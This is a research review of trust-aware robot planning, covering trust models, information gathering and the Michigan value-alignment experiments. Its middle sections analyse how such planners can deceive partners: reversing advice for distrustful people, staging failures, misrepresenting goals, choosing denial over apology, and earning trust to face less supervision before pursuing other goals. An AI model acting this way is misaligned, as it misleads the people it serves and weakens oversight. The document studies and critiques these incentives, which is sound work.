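V_k(x, b) = min over actions of { cost now + E[V_{k+1}(x′, b′)] }

V is now a cost to minimise, and b′ is the belief after the next observation. The planner chooses an action with a higher immediate cost if a sharper belief is likely to reduce later costs by more. It gathers information only if that could change its decisions.

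This calculation is intractable in all but the simplest cases. For every reply the person might give, the planner must compute the belief that would follow and the best action from there. In the search task, the accept-or-refuse replies to 40 recommendations can form more than a trillion sequences.

Hu and Fisac divide the practical alternatives into explicit and implicit methods. An explicit method adds a bonus for information to the robot's objective. This is easier to compute, but the designer has to choose the size of the bonus, and if it is too large, the robot will keep probing when the answer no longer matters. An implicit method approximates the ideal calculation, so the trade-off comes from the task itself. In their implicit method, the robot allows for future learning over the first few steps of its plan and then only uses what it has learned. It outperformed the leading method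 they compared it with in simulated driving, where the other driver might be attentive or distracted and might prefer either lane.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, had an autonomous car edge into a human driver's lane to see how the driver would respond. In simulations and a user study, this probing gave significantly better estimates of people's internal states than passive observation did. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) extends the idea to groups.

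A robot can also learn the person's goal by doing something useful and leaving the person to make a choice that reveals it. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) had a robot and a simulated person take turns preparing one of 30 recipes, and only the person knew which one. The robot looks for critical decision points, where people with different goals would do different things next. If the person seems to be making either oatmeal or a parfait, the robot fetches a spoon, which is useful for both. The person then fetches salt for oatmeal or sugar for a parfait.

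The robot scores possible sequences of moves on whether they would suit many recipes and on how much they would change its belief about the recipe. Ghose and colleagues found that it needed both parts of the score. With only the first, it predicted the recipe well but wasted steps, and with only the second, it wasted fewer steps but predicted poorly.

With both parts, the team needed an average of 0.70 steps more than the 18.7 in a perfect run. It needed 7.02 extra steps with a planner, adapted from autonomous driving, that gathered information and favoured actions that fitted the most likely recipe. It needed 11.0 extra steps with a robot that updated its belief and simply helped with the most likely recipe.

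These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The simulated people followed the same recipe structures that Ghose and colleagues used to train the robot's predictions, and they never changed their minds. The tests on a physical robot covered two recipes, with one of the researchers as the partner. The robot took one extra step on one recipe and three on the other, compared with seven to ten for the other methods.

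### Planning when trust is hidden

A robot that lacks the trust ratings given to the Michigan robot must infer trust from the person's behaviour while deciding how to act on it. Chen and colleagues model this as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which part of the state is hidden and the robot chooses actions based on its belief about the hidden part. In their table-clearing task, the robot can see which objects remain but not how much the person trusts it, so it assigns a probability to each trust level from 1 to 7.

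The team's reward depends on the object and on whether the person steps in to move it:

| | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues fitted their model to data from 222 people recruited online. Participants watched videos of the robot, decided whether to step in, and rated their trust after each object. The robot always succeeded in one round of data collection and often failed in another. The model predicts the next level of trust from the current one, using a separate straight-line relationship for each object and outcome. Successes raised trust and failures lowered it, and trust dropped more among people who had trusted the robot more. When people stepped in, trust stayed level or fell slightly.

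In the model, trust affects behaviour through the person's belief that the robot will succeed. If b is that belief, the person lets the robot continue with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure)))

In the model, someone who thinks the robot has a 75% chance of succeeding with the wine glass expects a reward of zero and lets it continue half the time. At 90%, they let it continue 86% of the time. This model fitted the data slightly better than one in which the belief never changed (log-likelihood −153.37 against −156.40). But it uses two numbers per object instead of one, so the fit alone is weak evidence that trust matters, and the experiments provide stronger evidence.

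Chen and colleagues compared the trust planner with a planner that ignored trust, using 201 new participants online and 20 who worked with a real robot arm. Each person saw only one planner. The robot always succeeded, and it estimated trust without access to the participants' questionnaire answers. The planner that ignored trust had the robot start with the glass, then move on to the can and then the bottles, whereas the trust planner left the glass until last.

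Teams with the trust planner earned significantly more reward in both experiments (p = 0.006 online and p = 0.004 in person), because people stepped in less. Online, people stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In person, nobody stepped in for the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass.

Average trust, however, did not differ significantly between the groups. Chen and colleagues suggest this is partly because early successes raise trust more than later ones. Many people stopped the other planner when it started with the glass, but those who let it continue gained a lot of trust. The trust planner did better by attempting the risky objects after trust had grown, so comparing average trust would not have shown its advantage.

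The comparison doesn't show that a robot needs a model of trust to get this result. A fixed rule of moving the safest objects first would have produced much the same order, but Chen and colleagues did not test one. Since the robot never failed, every intervention was a mistake by the designer's standard, so the comparison favours any planner that discourages people from stepping in.

A trust model is more useful when the right action depends on the particular person. In a further simulation, the robot had a 90% chance of dropping the glass, so the team did better if the person stepped in. Chen and colleagues also allowed the robot to fail deliberately and reduced the reward for moving a bottle to 0.3. The planner now started with the can. Most people let the robot move a bottle whatever their trust, so starting with a bottle would reveal little, and starting with the glass would risk breaking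 it. People with low trust are more likely to step in when the robot reaches for the can. If the person stepped in, the robot went on to the glass, expecting them to step in again. If they didn't, it inferred that their trust was high and deliberately failed with the bottles to lower it before reaching for the glass. The reward function contained no bonus for information, so the robot tested the person's trust only because doing so would increase its later reward.

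## Can planning with a trust model lead the robot to manipulate its partner?

Trust-aware planning does not require the robot to give good advice. The planner will choose misleading advice whenever it predicts that the person's response will lead to more reward, even if no one programmed the robot to deceive. How often this happens depends largely on how the designers assume people act when they distrust the robot.

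### When distrust is useful to the robot

Guo and colleagues' 2021 simulations compared two models of how a person responds to a robot's advice. In both, the person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust, t. A person who doesn't follow it makes their own choice in the disuse model, and does the opposite of what the robot recommends in the reverse-psychology model.

Suppose the robot expects one action to earn D more than the other. By recommending the better action instead of the worse one, it gains:

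- t × D if a distrustful person ignores it
- (2t − 1) × D if a distrustful person does the opposite

The first quantity is never negative. The second is negative whenever trust is below 0.5, so the robot does better by recommending the wrong action. When trust is 0.2, a contrary person who hears bad advice will do the right thing 80% of the time. The robot can steer a person who reliably defies it as easily as one who reliably obeys it. When trust is 0.5, the robot's advice has no effect.

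In the simulations, a person and a robot searched 15 sites for threats, and the robot advised whether to wear protective gear. Trust followed the Beta model, with gains of 10 for a success and 20 for a failure, and started at either 0.67 or 0.33. Guo and colleagues ran each condition 10,000 times. When the robot assumed reverse psychology, it gave honest advice to people who trusted it and reversed its advice for people who didn't. At every site but the last, it switched between the two at a trust level slightly above 0.5, because failures move trust further than successes, so distrust builds faster.

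In this task, distrust also makes a contrary person more predictable than trust does. The probability of a threat is equally likely to take any value, so even an accurate robot's best guess is right only about three times in four. With these gains, trust would settle near 0.60 for an honest robot and near 0.14 for one that always reversed its advice. A contrary person would therefore obey the honest robot 60% of the time and defy the reversing robot 86% of the time. If trust started at 0.33, an honest robot would also need about 20 sites to raise it to 0.5, and the mission has only 15.

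To correct this behaviour, Guo and colleagues added a trust-seeking term to the reward:

reward at site k = task reward + λ(k) if the advice raises trust

The bonus λ(k) falls from about 30 points at the first site to less than 0.1 at the last. For comparison, wearing the gear when there is a threat saves 49 points. With the bonus, the robot gave honest advice for most levels of trust early in the mission, but near the end it still reversed its advice for distrustful people.

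The table gives the mean task reward and final trust for an accurate robot that starts with trust of 0.33.

| What a distrustful person does | What the robot assumes | Task reward only | With the trust-seeking term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite | The opposite | −768, trust 0.22 | −833, trust 0.35 |
| Ignores the robot | Ignores the robot | −711, trust 0.48 | −713, trust 0.48 |
| Ignores the robot | The opposite | −809, trust 0.22 | −763, trust 0.35 |
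| The opposite | Ignores the robot | −878, trust 0.48 | −877, trust 0.48 |

With a contrary person, the correction lowers the mission's score by 65 points, or about 8%, and trust ends barely higher than it started. When trust starts at 0.67, the score falls by only 3 points. The correction improves the score when the robot wrongly expects people to defy it, because honest advice then helps those who follow it.

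Guo and colleagues cite evidence of reverse psychology between people, but they don't estimate how many people would respond to a robot this way. Their figures suggest that planning for reverse psychology earns the robot more on average only if at least 47% of its partners do the opposite of what it recommends when they distrust it. Otherwise, the robot does better by assuming that distrustful people will ignore its recommendations, and that assumption also gives it no incentive to mislead them.

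The size of the bonus in these simulations was fairly arbitrary. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, replaced it with one whose cost the designer can limit in advance. They give every state of trust a value, Φ, and pay the robot for moving to a state with a higher one:

bonus = γ Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

When the discounted bonuses are added up over a mission, all but the first and last values of Φ cancel. The designer can therefore choose Φ to keep the expected loss of task reward within a set limit. In one simulated case, the chance of a threat was 6% and the honest advice was to skip the gear. Without the bonus, the robot reversed this advice once trust fell below about 0.5. With a limit of 30 points, it gave honest advice over a wider range of trust, and with a limit of 300, it did so in most cases.

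The guarantee limits lost reward but does not ensure honesty, so a designer who will accept only a small loss may have to accept a lot of misleading advice. In both papers, the simulated person and robot have exactly the same task reward. Sharing the person's goals does not stop the robot from misleading them if it predicts they will do the opposite of what it says.

### Failing on purpose

A robot can also benefit from distrust when its partner is not contrary. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues described earlier, the robot has a 90% chance of dropping the wine glass. It deliberately fails with the water bottles so that a trusting person will step in and take the glass.

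The rewards explain why. The average reward is −7.8 points if the robot tries the glass (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9), compared with 0 if the person takes it. Deliberately failing with all three bottles loses at most 0.9 points, because Chen and colleagues had cut the reward for each bottle to 0.3. Failing therefore raises the expected total reward if it makes the person more than about 12 percentage points more likely to step in for the glass. At the original reward of 1 point per bottle, the increase would have to be about 38 percentage points.

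Chen and colleagues compared this planner with one that maximised trust instead of reward. The trust-maximising planner started with the glass. Trust is lowest at the beginning, so the person is most likely to step in then, before the robot can fail. If the robot does drop the glass, trust also falls less than it would later, when it is higher. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the average reward was −1.36 for the reward-maximising planner and −1.65 for the trust-maximising one. The difference is modest, but it shows that more trust can lead to a worse result when the robot is bad at part of the job.

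Nobody has shown that staged failures would affect people the way the fitted model predicts, because the robot never failed in the experiments that compared planners.

### Calibration or deception?

Chen and colleagues describe the deliberate failures as calibrating trust, which usually means matching trust to what the robot can do. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue for this match in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, and they want robots to achieve it partly by communicating their intentions and goals clearly.

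By this standard, the staged failures make the person suitably wary about the glass, but also mislead them into thinking that the robot can't move a plastic bottle, which it does well. The model doesn't capture this error because it represents trust in the whole robot as a single number. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a separate measure for each ability might be more accurate.

The staged failures are deception, even though they make the person's trust more accurate about the glass, the object that matters most. They work only if the person doesn't know that the robot dropped the bottles on purpose, because someone who knew would have no reason to think it clumsy. A warning that the robot often drops glasses would work even if the person knew why the robot was giving it. The best defence of the robot is that its deception leads to a better result under the rewards it shares with the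 person, who would presumably rather lift the glass than sweep it up.

Chen's robot arm could not speak, so it had no honest way to ask for help. The robot in *When To Seek Help* (2024), which collects objects under supervision, can ask. Its planner also treats trust as hidden and tries to maximise team performance. In experiments with people, it did better than the best policy that ignored trust. The researchers' estimates suggest that asking for help with a difficult object can raise trust. A designer worried about deliberate failure could start by giving the robot a way to ask for help.

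A system can plan around a person's likely response without deceiving them. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a system at Alibaba's warehouses that recommends boxes for workers to pack. Researchers changed the recommended size for orders where workers were likely to overrule the system. Workers then departed from its advice 19.3% less often, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

Deception may also damage kinds of trust that these planners leave out. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) compared a straightforward handover with a playfully deceptive one. People enjoyed the deceptive handover more and rated that robot slightly more competent, but also less reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent, and they felt less safe with it. A planner that tracks only whether people think the robot can do the job would miss most of this damage.

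Rewarding trust does not guarantee honesty either. In the hospital delivery study, Mangalindan and colleagues estimated the probability that high trust persists after the robot fails. It was 0.88 if the robot denied responsibility, 0.83 if it explained the failure, and 0.67 if it apologised and promised to do better. A planner that used these estimates to maximise trust would choose denial for a trusting person. The researchers advise against denial when the robot is at fault, but a reward for trust does not include that exception unless the designer adds it.

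### When the person doesn't know the robot's goals

In the examples so far, the robot misled people about the task or its own abilities, but it can also mislead them about its goals. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) studies a person who has to infer the robot's goals from its actions. A trusting person assumes that the robot acts as if the person already knew its goals, and so never acts to influence what the person believes about them. In the Michigan model, trust instead concerns whether the robot will help.

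In the main example, a person and a robot set a table in two turns. Each can carry up to two plates per turn, but they can't both carry plates in the same turn. Both gain a point for every plate on the table and lose points for their own effort, which grows with the square of the number of plates they carry. The weight on effort is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person. If the person knew this, the robot would carry two plates each turn.

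| | Person knows the robot's effort cost | Person trusts the robot's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Plates the robot carries in each turn | 2, then 2 | 1, then 0 |
| Plates the person carries in each turn | 0, then 0 | 0, then 2 |
| Robot's reward | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Person's reward | 4 | 2 |

A robot acting openly would stop at one plate only if its effort cost were above one third. So when the trusting person sees the robot bring a single plate, they conclude that carrying is hard for it and fetch two themselves. The robot gains 0.4 points, the person loses 2, and the table ends up one plate short. A fully rational person who expected robots to have low effort costs would recognise the deception, but one without that expectation could still be deceived.

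Misleading behaviour did not always hurt the person. Losey and Sadigh also simulated a human and a robot pushing a table towards a goal. The robot first pulled the table the wrong way, which convinced the human that it gave little weight to the goal, so the human did more of the pushing. This lowered the total cost for both of them compared with two robots that always pushed towards the goal. If the simulated human did not learn from the robot's actions, the same behaviour could leave the robot worse off.

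In a study with ten people, participants and a virtual robot balanced a pendulum on a cart. One version of the robot always helped, while the other unbalanced the pendulum at the start to get the person more involved. Participants did more of the work with the second version, though the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. They also tended to conclude, wrongly, that keeping it upright was not this robot's goal. They rated their agreement that it was at 3.45 out of 7, compared with 5.60 for the helpful version, yet were about as confident in both cases that they understood the robot's goal. The researchers scripted the unbalancing, so the study is evidence that people can be misled in this way, but not that a planner would discover the tactic and use it. They suggest that the technique could help in rehabilitation, where patients may let a robot do too much for them.

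Trust can also give the robot more freedom by reducing supervision. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2021) models a supervisor who checks on the robot less often as trust rises. When trust is low, the robot explains itself or follows the plan the supervisor expects, even if this is less efficient. When trust is high, it can choose a more efficient plan that might look wrong. The researchers assume that the robot understands the task correctly, so the supervisor loses little by checking less often. A robot with different goals could use the same strategy to avoid being stopped.

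### Is it enough for the robot and the person to want the same thing?

Bhat and colleagues argued in 2023 that their bounded-rationality-disuse model eliminates manipulation as long as the robot and the person share values, and concluded that the robot needs no trust-seeking term. They did not prove this, and it is only mostly right.

The model removes the incentive to reverse advice for distrustful people, so honest advice is always best at the last site. At earlier sites, the advice's effect on trust also matters, and sound advice can still count as a failure under the Michigan rule.

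Suppose the robot and the person both have a health weight of 0.8, and a site has a 26% chance of a threat. With the simulation's penalties, using the armoured robot has an expected loss of 2, slightly better than 2.08 for going in unprotected. But because the site is probably safe, advice to use the armoured robot has a 74% chance of counting as a failure. At trust of 0.67, recommending going in unprotected loses about 0.05 points now, but makes the advice 48 percentage points more likely to count as a success. If 39 sites remain, each with a 40% chance of a threat, the extra trust is worth roughly 0.2 points, because the person will be more likely to accept sound advice at those sites. The planner therefore scores higher by recommending the worse action, which will probably look right afterwards, even though the robot and the person have the same health weight.

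The harm here is tiny, and it would disappear if people judged advice by its expected reward. A trust-seeking term would make it worse by giving the robot extra reward for advice that is likely to look right. Bhat and colleagues therefore have good reason to leave the term out, although their model still leaves some incentive to mislead.

Their claim also depends on what the robot can do and what information it has. Chen's robot shared its partner's rewards and its model did not predict defiance, but its plan still favoured lower trust because it could not recommend that the person take the glass. The Michigan recommender can always recommend the better action. Guo and colleagues also tested a planner that treated the person's information as more accurate than the robot's. For that planner, low trust was more valuable than high trust, even with a person who simply ignored bad advisers.

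### Knowing the person's values and pursuing others

The Michigan claim does not cover a non-adaptive learner, because the learner's values can differ from the person's. In the bounded-rationality-disuse model, this learner never benefits from distrust, so it has an incentive to win more trust than it deserves.

A non-adaptive learner might have a health weight of 0.5 while its partner has one of 0.8. At a site with a 90% chance of a threat, the robot prefers that the person go in unprotected, by 0.5 points. At trust of 0.67, recommending the armoured robot instead lowers its expected reward by about 0.33 points, but this advice will almost certainly look right to the person. If later sites have a 50% chance of a threat, the robot prefers going in unprotected by 2.5 points, while the person is 2 points better off with protection. The trust gained from the first recommendation makes up for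 the robot's loss within three such sites.

The robot therefore gives the person what they want where it loses little by doing so, then uses their trust to send them into danger elsewhere. By the person's own weights, each later recommendation to go in is worse for them than advice to use protection, by 2 points multiplied by their trust. If the robot learns a person's values without adopting those values, it can better predict which concessions will gain the person's trust.

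A trust-seeking term would not reliably solve this problem. While the bonus is large, it pushes the robot towards advice that succeeds by the person's standard, as if the robot had partly adopted their goals. But Guo's bonus shrinks as the mission goes on, so a non-adaptive learner could earn it early by giving such advice and then use the accumulated trust to pursue its own goals.

There is little sign that the Michigan robot succeeded in manipulating real people. Bhat and colleagues found that when the robot started from a uniform prior, trust averaged 0.45 for the non-adaptive learner and 0.42 for the non-learner, on a scale from 0 to 1. They did not measure how often either robot gave advice to gain influence later. They also did not tell the 24 participants which design they were working with, so participants did not know to be wary of advice from a robot that had learned their priorities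 but was pursuing different ones.

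## Does adopting the human's reward function raise trust?

In the Michigan studies, people trusted the robot more when it adopted their priorities than when it worked from a poor guess at them. When the robot started with a good guess, switching to each person's own priorities made no detectable difference to trust. The group's simulation helps explain why the starting guess matters.

### When a mismatch costs trust

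Bhat and colleagues simulated missions with various health weights for the person and the robot, and recorded the person's trust at the end. They took the simulated people's trust parameters from their 2022 study. Each site had a 30% chance of holding a threat in one set of missions and a 70% chance in another. The drone's threat estimate tended to be near 10% at empty sites and near 90% at sites with a gunman.

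Trust could end very low when a cautious person worked with a risk-taking robot, or vice versa, mainly when threats were common. When threats were rare, trust stayed high even between badly mismatched partners.

The pattern follows from the rule for judging advice, because people with different priorities judge the same advice differently only at sites with a gunman. The table shows roughly what trust would be after 40 sites, using the earlier starting values (α of 100, β of 50) and gains (10 for a success, 20 for a failure). It assumes that the drone always gives an accurate figure of either 10% or 90%, and that the robot recommends whatever its own weights favour.

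| Health weights | Threats at 10% of sites | Threats at 30% of sites | Threats at 70% of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 0.8, robot 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Person 0.3, robot 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Both 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Both 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

The last row matches the simulation's oddest result, in which two extremely cautious partners end up with low trust even though they want the same thing. The recommender suggests the armoured robot even where the drone reports 10%. Nine in ten of those buildings are empty, and the person counts each empty one as a failure.

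This person would trust a less cautious robot more. A robot with a health weight of 0.8 would advise going in without the armoured robot at the 10% sites and using it at the 90% sites. Nine in ten of its recommendations would look right, and trust would end at about 0.78. But by the person's own weights, its advice at the 10% sites is worse, with an expected loss of 0.95 compared with 0.5 for using the armoured robot.

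Bhat and colleagues conclude that fully adopting a person's values may not always be best, especially if the person is extremely cautious, because it could reduce both trust and performance. They suggest looking for a middle ground. The simulation supports only the claim about trust, since it did not measure performance, and that result depends on people judging advice by its outcome. If they judged it by expected reward, an extremely cautious person would trust a system that had adopted their values.

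The researchers also compared an adaptive robot with one whose health weight stayed at 0.5. The fixed robot favours going in unprotected unless a threat is certain. If p is the chance of a threat, going in unprotected has an expected loss of 5p, while using the armoured robot always has a loss of 5. This advice suited simulated people with health weights below 0.5, who trusted the two robots about equally. Those with higher weights lost trust in the fixed robot, and lost more as threats became more common, but the adaptive robot learned their preference and kept their trust.

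### Starting without a good guess

Bhat and colleagues ran the first test with people, the 12-person study, in which engineering students completed one mission with each of the three designs. The learning robots started from a uniform prior. On Muir's questionnaire, participants trusted the adaptive learner significantly more than the non-learner (p = 0.001) and the non-adaptive learner (p = 0.014). In the ratings participants gave after each site, average trust was significantly higher for the adaptive learner than for the non-learner (p = 0.044), but no other pair differed significantly.

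Participants also agreed with the adaptive learner more often than with either of the others. The paper concludes that adapting improved both trust and performance, but its results cover only trust and agreement.

Experiment 1 in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment* used the informed prior with 30 students. Experiment 2 repeated the comparison with 24 students and a uniform prior. The table gives the average results for both. Reliance intentions are participants' ratings, on a scale up to 7, of how willing they would be to rely on the robot. Workload comes from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding and frustrating a task felt.

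| Measure | Exp. 2 (uninformed prior): non-learner | Exp. 2: non-adaptive learner | Exp. 2: adaptive learner | Exp. 1 (informed prior): non-learner | Exp. 1: non-adaptive learner | Exp. 1: adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Trust after the last site (0 to 1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Muir's questionnaire (0 to 100) | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6 | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.3 |
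| Agreements (out of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Reliance intentions | 2.16 | 2.38 | 3.58 | 4.34 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| Workload | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 |
| Performance score | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |

In Experiment 2, the adaptive learner did better than both other designs on every measure of trust, on agreement and on reliance intentions (p ≤ 0.004). Average trust in the adaptive learner was 0.20 higher than in the non-adaptive learner, a large effect, and the gap had grown to 0.29 by the last site.

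This evidence comes from fewer people than the number of publications suggests. The human study in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, the book chapter that contains the simulation, is Experiment 2 again, with the same 24 participants and figures. The participants in the 12-person study may also be among these 24. That study used the same task, designs and prior, and its paper reports that more data were being collected. The reported ages are consistent with an overlap, since if the 12 were among the 24, the other 12 would average about 20.9 years old. None of the papers establishes whether the two groups overlap.

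If the researchers did look at the first 12 results before adding more people, the chance of a false positive would be somewhat higher than the p-values indicate. The main results in Experiment 2 are too strong to be explained by this. But the two studies should not count as independent confirmations of each other, and the evidence that adapting helps may come from only 24 people.

Bhat and colleagues present Experiment 2 as a test of their simulation, and its results match the simulation's prediction for a dangerous mission. But every mission had threats at 23 of the 40 sites, so the experiment could not test the other prediction, that a mismatch does little harm when threats are rare.

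### Starting with a good guess

With the informed prior in Experiment 1, average trust was almost the same for all three designs, at 0.73, 0.71 and 0.72. The designs also did not differ significantly in agreement, in workload or on the other trust measures. Bhat and colleagues suggest that the prior was already so close to participants' values that the adaptive learner had little to adjust.

According to the 12-person study, the uniform prior used for learning also set the weights of the robots that kept their own goals, and the same seems to be true of Experiment 2. The non-learner never updates its estimate of the person, so a different prior could change its advice only by changing its fixed weights. Average trust in the non-learner was 0.73 in Experiment 1 and 0.42 in Experiment 2. The two experiments had different participants, but they came from the same university and did the same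 task, so the fixed weights are the most likely reason for most of this difference.

The comparison robots in Experiment 2 were therefore a poor match for participants, most of whom probably cared more about health than time. If these robots used the simulation's penalties, their weights favoured going in unprotected at every site. Someone who always followed that advice would have met 23 gunmen and lost 5 points of health to each, or 115 points in total, which is more than a full health bar if the bar holds 100 points. Using the armoured robot at every site would have taken only about 10 of the 25 minutes. The papers give these penalties only for the simulation and do not report how often each robot recommended each action, so it isn't clear how bad the fixed robots' advice was.

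Experiment 2 thus shows that people trust a robot more if it learns to stop giving advice they dislike, but not that the robot needs separate weights for each person. In Experiment 1, participants trusted a robot with one fixed set of weights, fitted to earlier students, as much as one that adapted to each participant. Average trust in the fixed-weight robot was also higher than in Experiment 2's adaptive learner (0.73 compared with 0.65), though participants weren't randomly assigned between the experiments.

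This would make a good population average a simple substitute for personal adaptation, provided people are similar enough. All 54 participants were students at the University of Michigan, and the earlier participants who supplied the informed prior came from the same population. Suppose instead that half the users have a health weight of 0.9 and half have one of 0.3. A robot fixed at the average of 0.6 would recommend protection only when the chance of a threat was above 67%. The cautious half would want protection at a much lower chance of a threat, and the other half would never want it. Bhat and colleagues similarly argue that personal adaptation should matter more among diverse users or when a task's two goals are more evenly balanced.

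The only significant difference in Experiment 1 was that participants intended to rely less on the adaptive learner (3.70) than on the non-learner (4.34, p = 0.012). Bhat and colleagues suggest that even small adjustments may have made the adaptive learner harder to predict. It may also have started with a good estimate and moved away from it after misreading a few choices.

It could also be chance. The experiment compared the designs on seven main measures, and if these were independent, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one falsely significant result. But the adaptive learner also had the lowest average on Muir's questionnaire and the lowest performance score. Neither difference was significant, though they make a small real disadvantage a little more plausible.

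### Sharing priorities or just agreeing?

In Experiment 2, learning people's weights without adopting them raised average trust by only 0.03. A rough calculation from the published averages and test statistic gives a 95% interval from a loss of about 0.06 to a gain of about 0.12, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

Participants saw only the robot's advice, not its estimates of them. The non-adaptive learner's forecasts could therefore raise trust only by changing its recommendations, which it still based on its own reward weights. Participants agreed with it at 28.7 sites on average, almost the same as the 28.2 for the non-learner.

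Why the adaptive learner did better is less clear. Bhat and colleagues think that participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves and made much the same choices whichever robot they had. They think the adaptive learner learned to predict those choices and recommended them, and that this agreement raised trust and reduced workload. Results from both experiments fit this explanation. Average trust was 0.42 and 0.45 for the two robots that participants agreed with at about 28 sites, and between 0.65 and 0.73 for the four they agreed with at about 36.

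But people may trust such a robot because they recognise that it is helping them achieve their goals, which is trust in Lee and See's sense, or simply because they like being told that they are right. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because a robot that shares someone's priorities will usually agree with them. A useful comparison would be a robot that has no reward function and recommends whatever it predicts the person will choose next, based on their earlier choices. If people trusted that robot just as much, the Michigan result would reflect agreement more than shared values.

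An experimenter could also run the opposite comparison by making the recommender's private information about the danger much more important, so that a robot with the person's exact priorities would often have good reason to disagree with them. That would show whether people trust a robot that shares their priorities but gives advice they don't expect.

The study's design may also have exaggerated the differences. Each participant worked with all three robots, and in Experiment 2 two of the three probably gave advice that most participants disliked. The adaptive learner may therefore have seemed better than it would have on its own. Varying the order spreads such effects across the robots but doesn't remove them.

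### Feeling more successful without a clear gain

Trust rose in Experiment 2 without a clear improvement in performance. The adaptive learner's average score was 51.6, compared with 49.1 for the non-adaptive learner and 45.9 for the non-learner, but these differences were not significant. In Experiment 1, the adaptive learner scored lower than the non-learner (55.8 compared with 61.5), but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.136).

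Bhat and colleagues describe performance in Experiment 2 as "the same" for all three designs. That claim is too strong, because both experiments had too few participants to reliably detect a moderate effect. In Experiment 1, the 95% interval implied by the published figures runs from the adaptive learner performing about 11 points worse than the non-learner to no difference. The University of Michigan made the opposite mistake when it announced the study as the first to show that trust and team performance both improve when the robot adapts.

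In Experiment 2, participants rated their own performance higher with the adaptive learner than with the non-learner (p = 0.044) or the non-adaptive learner (p = 0.037), and they were less frustrated. Their overall workload was also lower, although the statistic printed for it, F(2,46) = 10872, must be wrong. A value that large would mean that everyone's workload changed by almost exactly the same amount from one robot to another. The standard deviations for the three robots would then be nearly identical, but they range from 10.6 to 14.9. A decimal point is probably missing, since a value of 10.872 would give a p-value of about 0.0001, which agrees with the printed p < 0.001. The book chapter repeats the error.

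The performance score also contains noise unrelated to the robot. Participants rated the importance of health and time again before each mission, so the same person could receive different scores for identical results. For example, a mission that ends with 60% of health and 20% of time remaining scores 52 if the participant gave health a weight of 0.8, and 44 if the weight was 0.6.

The score may also reward different choices from the ones the adaptive learner was designed to recommend. If health starts at 100, one unprotected encounter removes 5% of it, while a 15-second deployment uses 1% of the 25 minutes. For someone who weights health and time equally, the score therefore favours the armoured robot whenever the chance of a threat is above 20%. Under the simulation's penalties of 10 for health and 10 for time, the same person should use it only if a threat is certain. If the experiment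 used those penalties, the robot would estimate a health weight of about 0.83 for a person who said health and time mattered equally but made the choices that maximised their score.

The adaptive learner would still give such a person suitable advice, because it learns from their choices and not from what they say. A fixed robot with equal weights would keep giving them advice that lowered their score, even though its weights matched the ones they had stated. Participants were told only to finish quickly and protect the soldier, so there is little reason to think they were maximising this score.

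### Evidence from other robots and cars

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the Michigan experiments. Human tests of this kind are rare. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, describes only two studies in which people explored or interacted with a system to assess its alignment. It recommends involving people at more stages of the research.

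The closest independent evidence comes from automated driving, where a car can drive more or less aggressively to suit the person inside. According to Bhat and colleagues' summary, *Toward Adaptive Driving Styles for Automated Driving with Users' Trust and Preferences* (Natarajan, Akash and Misu, 2022) found that people trusted a car more when it continually adapted its style to their preferences, which could change during the drive. This agrees with Experiment 2, although the Michigan robot treats preferences as fixed.

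In a later experiment, *Driving Aggressively or Conservatively?* (Lee, Dong and colleagues, 2023) tested 36 people with a partly automated car that the driver has to supervise. Its driving style adapted to the driver's trust, adapted to the driver's preferences, or stayed fixed. Drivers preferred the car that adapted to their trust, and they took back control less often with it than with either of the others. This suggests that adopting people's preferences is not the best way to make them comfortable with a machine.

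Trust and preferences may be hard to separate in a car. Lee and colleagues found that drivers with more trust preferred more aggressive driving. *Investigating Users' Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation* (Sajedinia, Akash and colleagues, 2022) also found that trust helps determine which driving style a person prefers. Someone who starts to trust the car may become happy for it to drive faster, so a car that responds to trust may also be responding to a change in what the driver wants. In the Michigan model, by contrast, trust affects whether people follow advice but not how much they care about health.

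These three driving studies are independent of the Michigan group, but Akash and Misu worked on all of them, so they are not independent of one another. Other studies of driving style have found mixed results on whether people trust a car more when it drives the way they do. Some drivers want the car to be more cautious than they are. A robot that learns from how someone acts when they are in control may therefore learn the wrong preferences for when the robot is in control. The Michigan recommender largely avoids this problem because the person makes the final choice both while it learns and while it gives advice.

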